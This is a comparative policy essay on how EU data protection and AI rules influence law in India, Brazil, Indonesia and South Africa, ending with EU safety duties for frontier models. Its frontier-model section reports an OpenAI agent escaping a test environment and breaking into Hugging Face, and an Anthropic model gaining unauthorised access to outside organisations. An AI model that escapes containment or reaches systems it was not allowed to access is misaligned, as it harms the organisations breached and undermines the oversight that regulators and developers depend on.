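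The United States can also offer AI technology that the EU lacks. The joint statement promises more trade in the processors used to train and run AI, and Washington has begun to control access to the most advanced models. An Indian government that wants these processors and models has good reason to listen to American complaints about its AI law, even if no treaty requires it to.

### Which demands have changed Indian policy

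| Subject | What India has agreed in writing | Change in Indian policy |
|---|---|---|
| European-style AI rules | Nothing | None traceable to trade |
| Access to source code | A ban with exceptions, in the unsigned EU agreement | None yet |
| Free flow of data | A review within five years, in the EU agreement | None traceable to the EU agreement |
| Taxes on foreign digital services | Nothing in the joint statement with the United States | Both levies abolished by April 2025 |
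| Customs duties on electronic transmissions | Nothing | None |
| "Burdensome" digital practices | A promise to the United States to address them | None visible |
| American standards and tests | A promise to decide after the interim deal takes effect | None yet |

The EU has therefore obtained more precise commitments, but only the United States has obtained a clear change in policy. That change was easy for India because repealing the levies did not reduce protection for Indian consumers. It is therefore weak evidence that India would abandon an AI rule under similar pressure.

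Pressure can also keep a bill from reaching Parliament, and a table of laws would not show this. In 2024 the US-India Business Council, which represents American companies, asked India to rethink its draft Digital Competition Bill, which India has still not adopted. Some Indian companies also opposed the bill, so it is hard to say how much American pressure contributed to the delay.

On one view, India uses the rivalry between the EU and the United States to keep its freedom to regulate. A law modelled on the AI Act would please the EU, but the United States might consider it "burdensome", so India can tell each that a concession would damage its relations with the other. India announced its framework with the United States only eleven days after concluding its agreement with the EU, which at least shows that it was bargaining with both at once.

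A simpler explanation is that India refuses such commitments no matter who asks for them. It put off binding rules on data flows with Britain as well as with the EU, and The Week reported that India insisted on the primacy of its own governance in the American talks. A government with that preference would refuse even without the rivalry between the EU and the United States, although the rivalry may make refusing easier.

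The full agreement with the United States would help show which of the two explanations is right. If India accepts a rule on data flows that it refused to accept from the EU, American pressure will have outweighed India's own preference, and Britain can ask for the same rule. A broad ban on "burdensome" digital regulation would matter more for AI, because American companies could cite it against almost any requirement in an Indian AI law, including those borrowed from Europe.

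## Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa

In mid-2018, India and Brazil had similar data protection texts. The Srikrishna committee gave the Indian government its draft bill on 27 July. Eighteen days later, President Michel Temer signed Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD, from its Portuguese initials). Both score 10½ on the twelve-feature count used earlier for India's texts. Brazil's was already law, but India spent five years rewriting its draft and ended with a law that scores 4.

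### Three data laws and the GDPR

The table applies the same count to Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, with "partly" counting as half. The Indonesian column relies mainly on Rajah & Tann Asia's *PDP Law Updates*, a law firm's commentary on the regulation that implements the country's data law.

| Feature of the GDPR | Brazil (2018) | Indonesia (2022) | South Africa (2013) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal grounds besides consent | Kept | Kept | Kept |
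| Stricter rules for sensitive data | Kept | Partly: the list omits religion and ethnicity | Kept |
| Access and erasure | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Portability | Kept | Kept | Absent |
| Automated decisions | Partly: a review, but not necessarily by a human | Kept | Kept |
| Impact assessments | Partly: when the regulator asks | Kept | Partly: in secondary rules |
| Breach notice | Kept | Kept | Kept |
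| Conditions on transfers abroad | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Independent regulator | Kept | Absent so far | Kept |
| Limits on state exemptions | Kept | Partly: a law must authorise them, but need not be proportionate | Partly: legislation must contain safeguards, but need not be proportionate |
| Fines | Partly: 2% of Brazilian turnover, up to 50 million reais | Partly: 2% of annual revenue | Partly: up to 10 million rand |
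| Reach beyond the border | Kept | Kept, and wider | Partly: only foreign companies that use equipment in the country |
| Total | 10½ | 9½ | 9 |

The data protection laws of Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are all much closer to the GDPR than India's is. South Africa's has the lowest total of the three, partly because it is older than the GDPR and follows the EU's 1995 directive, which had no right to data portability and no fines set as a percentage of turnover.

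The differences between the three totals are too small to mean much. Indonesia loses only one point for not having a regulator, but without one, nobody can fine a company for breaking the rules that earned the other points. If the count measured protection that people can use today, Indonesia would be far behind Brazil and South Africa.

### Brazil's data law and its European reward

Brazil's presidents weakened its data protection law, the LGPD, in two places. President Michel Temer vetoed the clauses that created a data protection authority, arguing that Congress had no power to create one, and then set one up by decree inside his own office. It became formally autonomous only in 2022. The law also lets people affected by an automated decision ask for a review, but in 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed Congress's requirement that a human conduct it.

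If hiring software rejects a job applicant in São Paulo, she can ask the company to review the decision and explain the criteria it used, although another program could do the review. If the company refuses to explain on trade secret grounds, Brazil's data protection authority can audit the software for discrimination. An applicant in Pune can't request a review or an explanation, or rely on such an audit.

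The European Commission published a draft adequacy decision for Brazil in September 2025 and adopted it in January 2026, and Brazil recognised the EU's data protection in return. Few developing countries have adequacy decisions. In its January 2026 paper, ITIF counted 16 in operation, with Argentina and Uruguay the only Global South countries covered, and still listed Brazil among the countries waiting for one. ITIF also cites a study that found digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries with adequacy decisions.

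The timing only partly supports the idea that Brazil copied the GDPR in the hope of an adequacy decision, because Brazil passed the LGPD more than seven years before the decision and with no promise of one. The prospect probably mattered more after the law passed, when Brazil had to decide whether its regulator would stay in the president's office, because the EU requires an independent authority. India faced a similar choice in 2023 and chose a board that depends on the government. The EU offered both countries much the same reward, so the reward alone can't explain why they chose differently.

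### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, passed a short AI bill in 2021 that consisted mostly of principles. The Senate thought it too thin and appointed a commission of jurists to write a better one. The commission's rapporteur was Laura Schertel Mendes, a data protection scholar, and its December 2022 report surveyed AI regulation across the OECD. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco turned the commission's draft into bill PL 2338/2023, which the Senate passed with many changes on 10 December 2024.

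| | AI Act | Senate's text of PL 2338/2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nine, with military systems exempt | A similar list, plus autonomous weapons |
| Live face recognition by police | For listed serious crimes, threats and missing people, with a judge's or independent authority's approval | Also to carry out arrest warrants, recapture fugitives and catch people committing crimes punishable by more than two years |
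| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit and others, plus regulated products | A similar list of uses, plus self-driving vehicles; regulators can add to it |
| Rights of people affected | An explanation of some high-risk decisions; a complaint to an authority | For high-risk systems, an explanation, a way to contest the decision and human review; for all AI, information and freedom from unlawful discrimination |
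| General-purpose models | Documentation for all; safety duties above a threshold of computing power | A risk assessment for all; tests, documentation and energy saving for those with systemic risk, with no computing threshold |
| Copyrighted training data | Owners can opt out | Developers must disclose what they used, respect refusals and pay for commercial use |
| Fines | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Up to 2% of turnover in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais (about $9 million) per violation |

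The structure is clearly European. The AI Act also has a top tier of bans, a list of high-risk uses, a separate chapter on general-purpose models and the idea of "systemic risk", and the jurists had studied the European Commission's draft. Brazil took the simplest of the four routes described earlier, in which drafters use the EU text as a blueprint.

They also changed a good deal. The bill would give the applicant in São Paulo back the human review that Bolsonaro removed from the data law, at least for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring. In discussing the Brussels Effect, Almada and Anca Radu point out that if another country's law requires more than the AI Act, complying with the Act is not enough to comply with that law. A vendor that sells the same hiring software in Stuttgart and São Paulo would have to organise human reviewers for Brazil. Human review is among the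 protections that companies have most reason to leave out where no law requires it.

Other parts of Brazil's AI bill come from the country's own data protection law, the LGPD. The fines are the same, at up to 2% of Brazilian turnover with a cap of 50 million reais. The cap limits the fine for any company with Brazilian turnover above 2.5 billion reais, so a company with ten times that turnover would face a maximum fine of 0.2% of turnover. The data protection authority would coordinate the other regulators that supervise AI.

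The Senate made some concessions before the vote, including removing social networks' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list. The bill's exceptions for live face recognition are also wider than Europe's. Police could use it to find anyone with an outstanding arrest warrant, which in practice could justify scanning crowds almost anywhere.

#### Where the bill stands

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies since early 2025. On 9 June 2026 Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, postponed a vote because the text was still being written and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The text was the report by Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the bill (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Ribeiro was still in charge of the bill on 25 August,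 during the campaign for October's general election (PB Agora, 2026, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*).

The Chamber had therefore not formally amended the Senate's text by then. Motta's caution makes sense because, under Brazil's constitution, if the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can reject the amendments and send its own version to the president. A deal beforehand would help the deputies avoid a dispute they might lose. The bill can survive when a new Congress takes office in February 2027, because bills from the Senate are not shelved under the Chamber's rules, but some of the deputies who negotiated over it may not return.

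Deputies have meanwhile advanced smaller bills. In June the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that covers transparency, human review of automated decisions, data deletion and audits against discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). In August it approved an amendment to Brazil's 2014 internet law that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use, according to Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*. These are only committee votes, but they suggest that parts of the Senate's text, especially human review, have support among deputies even if the whole bill fails. Brazil could also end up with European-style protections spread across several laws, which would be harder to recognise as borrowed from Europe.

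American pressure has been heavier on Brazil than on India. In July 2025 President Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods and complained, among other things, about Brazilian court orders against American social networks. That month the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into Brazil's trade practices that covered digital services, electronic payments and limits on sending personal data abroad. These complaints were mainly about laws other than the AI bill. But the bill would make American developers pay Brazilian authors for training data, so a deputy who wants lower tariffs has a reason to drop or delay that requirement.

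### Indonesia's unfinished data law

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law is "touted to be modeled on the EU GDPR", although with differences, according to Chow, Dian and Bigi in *2022 Indonesian data protection law overview*. The layout of the Republic of Indonesia's *Law Number 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection* (2022) supports this. Much like the GDPR, it starts with general provisions and principles, then sets out people's rights and the duties of "controllers" and "processors", terms the GDPR also uses.

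Indonesia's data protection law reaches further beyond its borders than the GDPR. It covers any processing with legal consequences in Indonesia, or for Indonesian citizens abroad, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Indonesia’s Personal Data Protection Bill* notes. A Singaporean company that screens an Indonesian citizen living in Singapore could fall under it. People can also object to decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, according to Baker McKenzie's *Artificial Intelligence, Profiling and Automated Decision Making* (2025).

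Putting the law into practice has been slow. Companies had until October 2024 to comply, but the regulation explaining how did not come until 16 July 2026. Its 225 articles resemble the guidance on the GDPR in Europe. A company that relies on its "legitimate interests" must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned and record its reasoning. To transfer data abroad, a company needs an adequacy finding, standard contractual clauses or approved group rules, and it can rely on consent only for occasional transfers. Rajah & Tann Asia found that lawyers had been circulating copies since late August, although the government had not published the regulation on its official website. Penalties for breaking the regulation begin on 16 January 2027.

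It is unclear whether Indonesia will have an authority to impose them by then. In July a deputy minister said that the decree creating the data protection authority would be ready in about two months, almost four years after the law, according to PPC Land's *Indonesia's data law faces court test*. Rajah & Tann's commentary on the July regulation still describes the authority as yet to be established. Under a draft of the decree, described in Rajah & Tann Asia's *Indonesia’s PDP Law Updates*, the president would appoint the authority's head, and the authority would report to him through the communications ministry, which could not supervise its daily work. This would still fall some way short of the independence the GDPR requires, and the authority would have trouble investigating the government that appointed its head.

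Courts have filled a little of the gap. Rajah & Tann counted at least 23 criminal cases, seven civil cases and six constitutional decisions involving the law. In one of the civil cases, which is close to the hiring example, three former contract workers sued a company in West Jakarta in January 2026, claiming among other things that it had checked their credit histories without consent. The court had not ruled when Rajah & Tann wrote, but the case shows that workers can use the data law without waiting for a regulator.

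In a trade agreement of 19 February 2026, Indonesia promised to recognise the United States as a country with adequate data protection, a commitment the United States has not obtained from India. Indonesia copied the adequacy test from Europe but did not apply it in the European way, because it agreed the result in a trade negotiation before the authority meant to make the assessment existed. The agreement still needs ratification, and Rajah & Tann argue that it cannot replace an assessment by the authority. However, a new authority that reports to the president is unlikely to contradict his trade agreement.

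### Indonesia's presidential regulations on AI

Indonesia plans to regulate AI first by presidential decree and then by statute. The ministry has prepared two texts, one on AI ethics and one with a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029. The ethics text borrows from Europe most openly. Noer and Putra (2026), in *Consolidation Without Completion*, describe its risk classes as modelled on the AI Act. A commentary published by Mondaq goes through the draft of 27 January 2026 article by article:

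- "Unacceptable" risk covers AI that threatens users' safety and human rights. The draft's examples are social scoring and real-time face recognition in public "without a legal basis".
- "High" risk covers AI that may significantly affect areas such as employment, health, education, policing and access to finance, and any AI that uses "specific" personal data.
- "Low" risk covers the rest, such as a chatbot that gives out a government office's opening hours.

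The face recognition example is much weaker than the European ban it resembles, because any legal basis would be enough to permit the practice, and the state can create one by passing a law.

Indonesia's high-risk class is wider than Europe's in one respect, because it covers AI that uses "specific" data. Indonesia's data law defines this category to include health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal finances. A budgeting app that uses AI would therefore be high-risk in Indonesia, though it would ordinarily carry no special duties in the EU. The drafters took the tiers from Europe and used their own data law to define part of one, much as Brazil's senators took their fines from the LGPD.

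For high-risk systems, the Indonesian draft relies on companies to assess themselves for bias, accountability and privacy, whereas the AI Act uses conformity assessments and fines. Ministries monitor their sectors and receive complaints, which they may pass on to the company. Everyone has two years to prepare. The draft includes no licensing or sanctions, so even an "unacceptable" rating is closer to a warning than a ban. Kuniawan (2026) adds that the regulation would require labels on AI-generated content, but that it remained unclear who would enforce it.

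Noer and Putra defend the lighter approach as realistic because Indonesia's regulators are still learning how to oversee AI, and the country depends on foreign AI tools and cloud services that its authorities cannot easily regulate. They think strict rules would be "ultimately unenforceable". This is a fair argument against copying the conformity assessment, which even Europe was not ready to apply on time. It is a less convincing argument against penalties for the uses the draft calls unacceptable, since a government does not need technical standards to punish an agency or company that runs a social scoring scheme.

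Indonesia's data law, its version of the GDPR, may do more for a rejected job applicant than the ethics text. The July regulation lists artificial intelligence among the new technologies that require an impact assessment, and companies that skip the assessment can be fined up to 2% of their annual revenue. Once Indonesia has an authority to oversee the law, a company in Jakarta that buys hiring software will have an enforceable duty to consider the risks to applicants.

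#### ASEAN, neighbours and American companies

Europe is only one of Indonesia's models. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, published a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Singapore's framework heavily influenced it. Noer and Putra trace the draft's preference for self-assessment, and principles such as human-centredness, safety and transparency, partly to this guide. The draft therefore combines the EU's classification with ASEAN's approach to enforcement. But a presidential regulation is more formal than both Indonesia's 2023 circular on AI ethics and anything ASEAN asks for.

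Indonesian politicians seem to compare their country with its neighbours first. On 17 November 2026 a parliamentary commission proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Its deputy chair, Dave Laksono, argued that Indonesia had fallen behind Malaysia and Singapore, and mentioned Europe and the United States as distant places whose rules went deeper (Putra 2026, *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027*). If Malaysia passes an AI law that draws on Europe's, Indonesia might well copy Malaysia's. Europe's influence on Indonesia would then be indirect and difficult to measure.

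American companies have been closer to the drafting of Indonesia's AI roadmap than European officials appear to have been. Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to it, according to a member of the government's AI task force quoted in Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026). The roadmap is mostly about adopting AI. It would use AI to plan menus and monitor kitchens in the government's $15 billion free-meals programme, and it forecasts that AI could add 12% to GDP by 2030. *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (Juwita, 2026) describes the same industry as pressuring the government. That runs against the theory that multinationals already following EU rules ask other governments to adopt them.

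Indonesia has repeatedly delayed its AI rules. The government first aimed for 2025 and then for early 2026 (Juwita, 2025, *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*). In February, officials called the ethics regulation 90% complete. At the end of July it was awaiting the president's approval, and a deputy minister said a dedicated AI law would follow (MLex, 2026, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*). Noer and Putra blame the delays on disputes between ministries over a draft that gives the communications ministry a say in areas other ministries already regulate.

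The statute is further off. A 2026 Jakarta Post editorial, *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future*, called it "fundamentally insufficient" to rely on executive orders and decrees alone. But the head of parliament's legislation body told Laksono's commission that its bill could join the short-term list only if it came with the academic study that Indonesian bills require, and would otherwise have to go on the medium-term list. The commission is also still working on cybersecurity and broadcasting bills.

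### South Africa's older European inheritance

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) contains the clearest example of copied European text in the three countries' data laws. Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive protected people from decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, and gave as examples their performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability and conduct. Section 71 of POPIA lists all four in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, and adds location, health and personal preferences.

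Section 71 bars decisions based solely on an automated profile if they have legal consequences for someone or affect them substantially. There are exceptions for contracts and for decisions that a law or code of conduct allows. A company relying on the contract exception must either have given the person what she asked for or protect her interests. To protect them, it must let her respond and tell her enough about the logic behind the decision to do so. If hiring software in Johannesburg rejects an applicant, she can invoke this section today. Like the GDPR's rule, the section does not apply if a person gives the software's decision any real thought before approving it.

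The applicant in Johannesburg has another protection, which does not come from European law. The Employment Equity Act of 1998, which parliament passed to undo apartheid in the workplace, bars unfair discrimination against job applicants. It also prohibits psychological tests "and other similar assessments" unless they are valid, fair to everyone and not biased against any group. It is debatable whether software that ranks CVs counts as a similar assessment. If it does, South Africa has for more than 25 years had something like the AI Act's duty to check hiring systems for bias. The applicant in Pune has no general law of this kind, which is one reason a European-style AI law would do more for her than for someone in Johannesburg.

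South Africa has gained little from the EU for its data protection law, POPIA. The law reform body that drafted it hoped it would satisfy the EU's adequacy test, and the country had a commercial interest in this, since ITIF reports that the EU accounts for 40% of its e-commerce trade. But ITIF found in January 2026 that no country in sub-Saharan Africa had an adequacy decision. South Africa was also slow to apply the law, and companies did not have to comply until July 2021, nearly eight years after parliament passed it.

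#### The withdrawn AI policy

South Africa has no AI law and, since April 2026, no draft AI policy. The cabinet approved a draft for public comment, and the government published it on 10 April with comments due by 10 June. It was withdrawn later that month. *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), from the government news service SAnews, describes a draft based on principles such as fairness between generations. The deputy president had said it would lead to separate strategies for manufacturing, energy, transport and other sectors. The plan described is closer to the sector-by-sector approach of India's Guidelines than to a single law with risk classes.

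Two weeks after publication, the news site News24 found that several academic journals in the draft's reference list were "completely fictitious", apparently because someone had used AI to write the draft. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, confirmed this and withdrew the document on 26 April, saying the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility of the draft policy". The cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that the policy could be reworked (SAnews, *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy*, 2026), and a notice of 12 June made it official (ITWeb, *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted*, 2026).

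A ministry with enough specialists would have noticed that its sources did not exist. The shortage of experts that makes the AI Act hard to copy can also keep a country from writing its own policy.

*Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (Schutters, 2026) reports that in September Malatsi promised a new draft by March. According to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026), the draft is due before the cabinet by March 2027, and public comment will come only after that. If the government again allows two months for comments, that stage would last until the middle of 2027, and a bill would come later still.

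South Africa's parliament may legislate before the government finishes its AI policy. In November the officials rewriting the policy told parliament's communications committee that they had no mandate to brief it, and members began to consider a dedicated AI act, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). Nobody has written a bill yet, so its content is speculation, but the committee's impatience could favour the European model. Members who want a law quickly, without a finished policy to work from, would find the EU's AI Act the most complete text available.

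### Does a European data law predict a European AI law?

| | Brazil | Indonesia | South Africa | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data law's likeness to the GDPR, out of 12 | 10½ | 9½ | 9 | 4 |
| EU adequacy decision | Since January 2026 | None | None | None |
| AI rules and proposals | Bill passed by the Senate, waiting in the Chamber | Draft presidential regulations; statute proposed for 2027 | Draft policy withdrawn; new one due by March 2027 | Voluntary guidelines, binding labels, a law promised |
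| Likeness to the AI Act | High, with stronger individual rights | Risk classes, but no sanctions | Unknown | Low so far |
| Main route for European ideas | Blueprint, with adequacy as a later reward | Blueprint for the data law and risk classes, mixed with ASEAN's guide | Blueprint, from the 1995 directive | Blueprint, mostly for definitions |
| Main obstacles | The two houses' disagreement, elections, American pressure | Rivalry between ministries, a missing regulator, American companies | Lack of expertise | The state's wish to keep its own powers, American pressure |

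Brazil has both the data law and the AI proposal closest to Europe's, India is last on both, and Indonesia is between them. South Africa cannot be ranked because it has no AI text. The matching order suggests a link between data laws and AI proposals, but only weakly, because three countries would fall into the same order on both counts one time in six if the two were unrelated.

A country can evidently meet the EU's standards on data protection without adopting its approach to AI. Japan and South Korea, which are outside this group, both have data laws that the EU has found adequate, but neither closely followed the AI Act's stricter requirements.

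The comparison is also uneven because the data laws are finished and the AI laws are still drafts. Brazil's lead over the other three countries depends heavily on an AI bill that only one house has passed. India's data protection draft lost most of its resemblance to the GDPR before it became law, and the same could happen to Brazil's bill. If the Chamber removes the payments for training data and weakens the rights of people affected, Brazil will still have a risk-based AI law, but a much less demanding one.

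There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that lawmakers reuse parts of data laws in AI laws. Brazil's AI bill makes the data protection authority the coordinator and copies the data law's fines. Indonesia's draft defines high risk partly by the data law's list of "specific" data, and Indonesia's data regulation already requires impact assessments for AI. Officials and lawyers in both countries had learned to regulate data in the European manner and had institutions and categories ready when AI came up. Indian drafters have less to build on because their data law has a weaker regulator and fewer categories.

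A good data law could also make new AI rules seem less necessary. South Africa already has a right covering automated decisions and a strict law on discrimination in hiring, so its parliament could reasonably decide that it needs fewer new rules for AI. Of the four countries, India gives rejected applicants the weakest protection and so has the most to gain from rules like those in the AI Act's high-risk chapter, but its data law suggests that it is the least likely to adopt them.

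None of the countries with a published proposal on training data follows Europe. Brazil's senators want developers to pay for the copyrighted work they use. Indonesia is amending its copyright law to require licences for training data, according to Noer and Putra. An Indian committee has proposed compulsory royalties. All three countries buy most of their AI from abroad and have many authors and musicians whose work foreign companies use, so they have more reason than Europe to want payment and less reason to fear driving developers away.

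## Safety requirements for frontier models

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to test and secure general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its nearest term for frontier models. A company can build different hiring software for each country, but hardly any company could afford to train a frontier model twice, so Indians will probably use the models tested for the EU.

### The European duties

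The Act classifies models with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk. Because capabilities are hard to measure, it uses the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if it considers the model equally capable or influential. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing.

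Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models, including some well behind the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a new threshold, but the Commission had not promised one.

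The provider of a model with systemic risk has five main duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* set out:

- notify the Commission, within two weeks of knowing that the model will meet the threshold
- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
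- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on from theft and attack

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's notice *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence that runs from requesting documents to testing the model. For this testing, the Commission can demand the source code, the weights (the numbers that training produces) and access to the servers that run the model, under a regulation in force since 10 August 2026 and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The same regulation lets the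 Commission make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can also keep a model off the market before opening full proceedings.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The AI Act does not specify which tests to run or how secure the servers must be. Independent experts filled in these details in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced.

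A developer that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing risks and apply it throughout the model's life. It must consider four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. For each, it decides in advance how much risk is acceptable, then tests the model and gives the AI Office a report by the time of release. Outside evaluators must normally take part. The deadlines for a first incident report range from two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days, for serious harm to someone's health.

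The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). The list includes no Indian or Chinese developers. TechInformed pointed out the absence of Chinese developers when the Commission first published the list.

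Meta and the Chinese developers, which have not signed the code of practice, must still obey the AI Act if they offer their models in Europe, and must show that they comply in some other way. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance, because only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of it. By October 2026 the European Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

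### What the AI Office has done since August

Before August 2026, European officials could inspect a model only if its developer agreed. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI agreed, while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos, whose skill at cyberattacks worried them.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Most apparently had to answer only questions about copyright. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI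 Lab Security Requests* (2026) says that a smaller group of leading developers had to explain how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing their models. The AI Office also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, whether they acted on the evaluators' advice, and how they monitored use after release.

Last summer, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which relies on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026)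 reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

The AI Act may not cover these incidents. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the duties apply once a model is on the market, and that OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in as internal and never released. However, the Act requires developers to notify the Commission while a model is still in development, which suggests that some of their duties begin before release. If the lawyers are right, the European rules do not cover some of the most dangerous work on frontier models, so they cannot protect India or any other country from it.

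The AI Office has so far announced no fines or recalls. Uuk summarises an open letter complaining that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asking the EU to build the capacity to check. That will require staff, and 40 of the office's 140 staff members worked on AI safety earlier this year, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

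### How far an Indian model is from the threshold

A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a model as

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects the model.

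Sarvam-105B is one of the largest models trained in India. The Bengaluru company Sarvam AI presented it at the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It has 105 billion parameters but uses only some of them for any one token, so the active parameters are the ones to count. Sarvam has published figures of about 10.3 billion active parameters and 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (10.3 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.4 × 10²³.

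This is about 7% of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Act also counts later training stages, such as practice on tasks, which the rule of thumb leaves out. Those stages would have to use more than twelve times as much computing as the first stage for the model to reach the threshold. Even if all 105 billion parameters were active, the estimate would be only 7.6 × 10²⁴.

If Sarvam offered the model in Europe, it would have the lighter duties that apply to all general-purpose models, a category that the Commission generally considers to start at 10²³ operations. It would be exempt from some of these duties because it released the model under an open licence. To cross the higher threshold with the same amount of text, the model would need about 139 billion active parameters, more than thirteen times as many as it has.

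India could therefore copy the European threshold without burdening Sarvam. Because the rule would apply mostly to American and Chinese developers, it would be easy to pass in New Delhi. But American negotiators could call it discriminatory, as they did with India's tax on foreign e-commerce companies.

### Why these duties should travel furthest

A separate Indian version of a frontier model would need a second training run, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It would save few if any sales, because testing a model for its ability to help build weapons gives Indian customers no reason to leave. Under the one-version rule, the developer therefore sells the same model everywhere.

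Security is an even clearer case, because a developer that protects a model's weights only on its European servers has not protected the model. A thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Mumbai gets the same model as one who copies them in Frankfurt.

Filters are easier to vary by country. Many developers run a second, smaller model that blocks dangerous questions and answers, and they could switch it off for Indian accounts without any new training. But someone in India could use the unfiltered model to launch a cyberattack on a hospital in Lyon. A developer that allowed this would not have reduced the risk to Europe, so it has a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep the filter on worldwide. This argument applies to dangers that cross borders, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, but not to a campaign of caste hatred in Bihar, which is unlikely to reach Europe.

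It is harder to show that Indians owe these protections to the AI Act. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than a year before the European duties began, sixteen AI companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and some had already done so. They also had their own reasons to test, such as fear of lawsuits and of a disaster that would ruin the company. Better evidence would come from practices that are required only by the Code, such as specific tests for harmful manipulation. If developers adopted these practices in late 2025 and applied the results to the model they sell in India, that would be de facto diffusion.

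The argument also assumes that Indians use models whose developers care about the European market. But an Indian startup can download a Chinese model for free, remove its safeguards and build a product on it without anyone involved having to deal with EU regulators.

### What Indians would still lack

The AI Act defines systemic risk by its "significant impact on the Union market", in the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. The Act does not require developers to look for dangers that would arise only in India. The Commission likewise asked OpenAI and Anthropic where the incidents had affected the EU.

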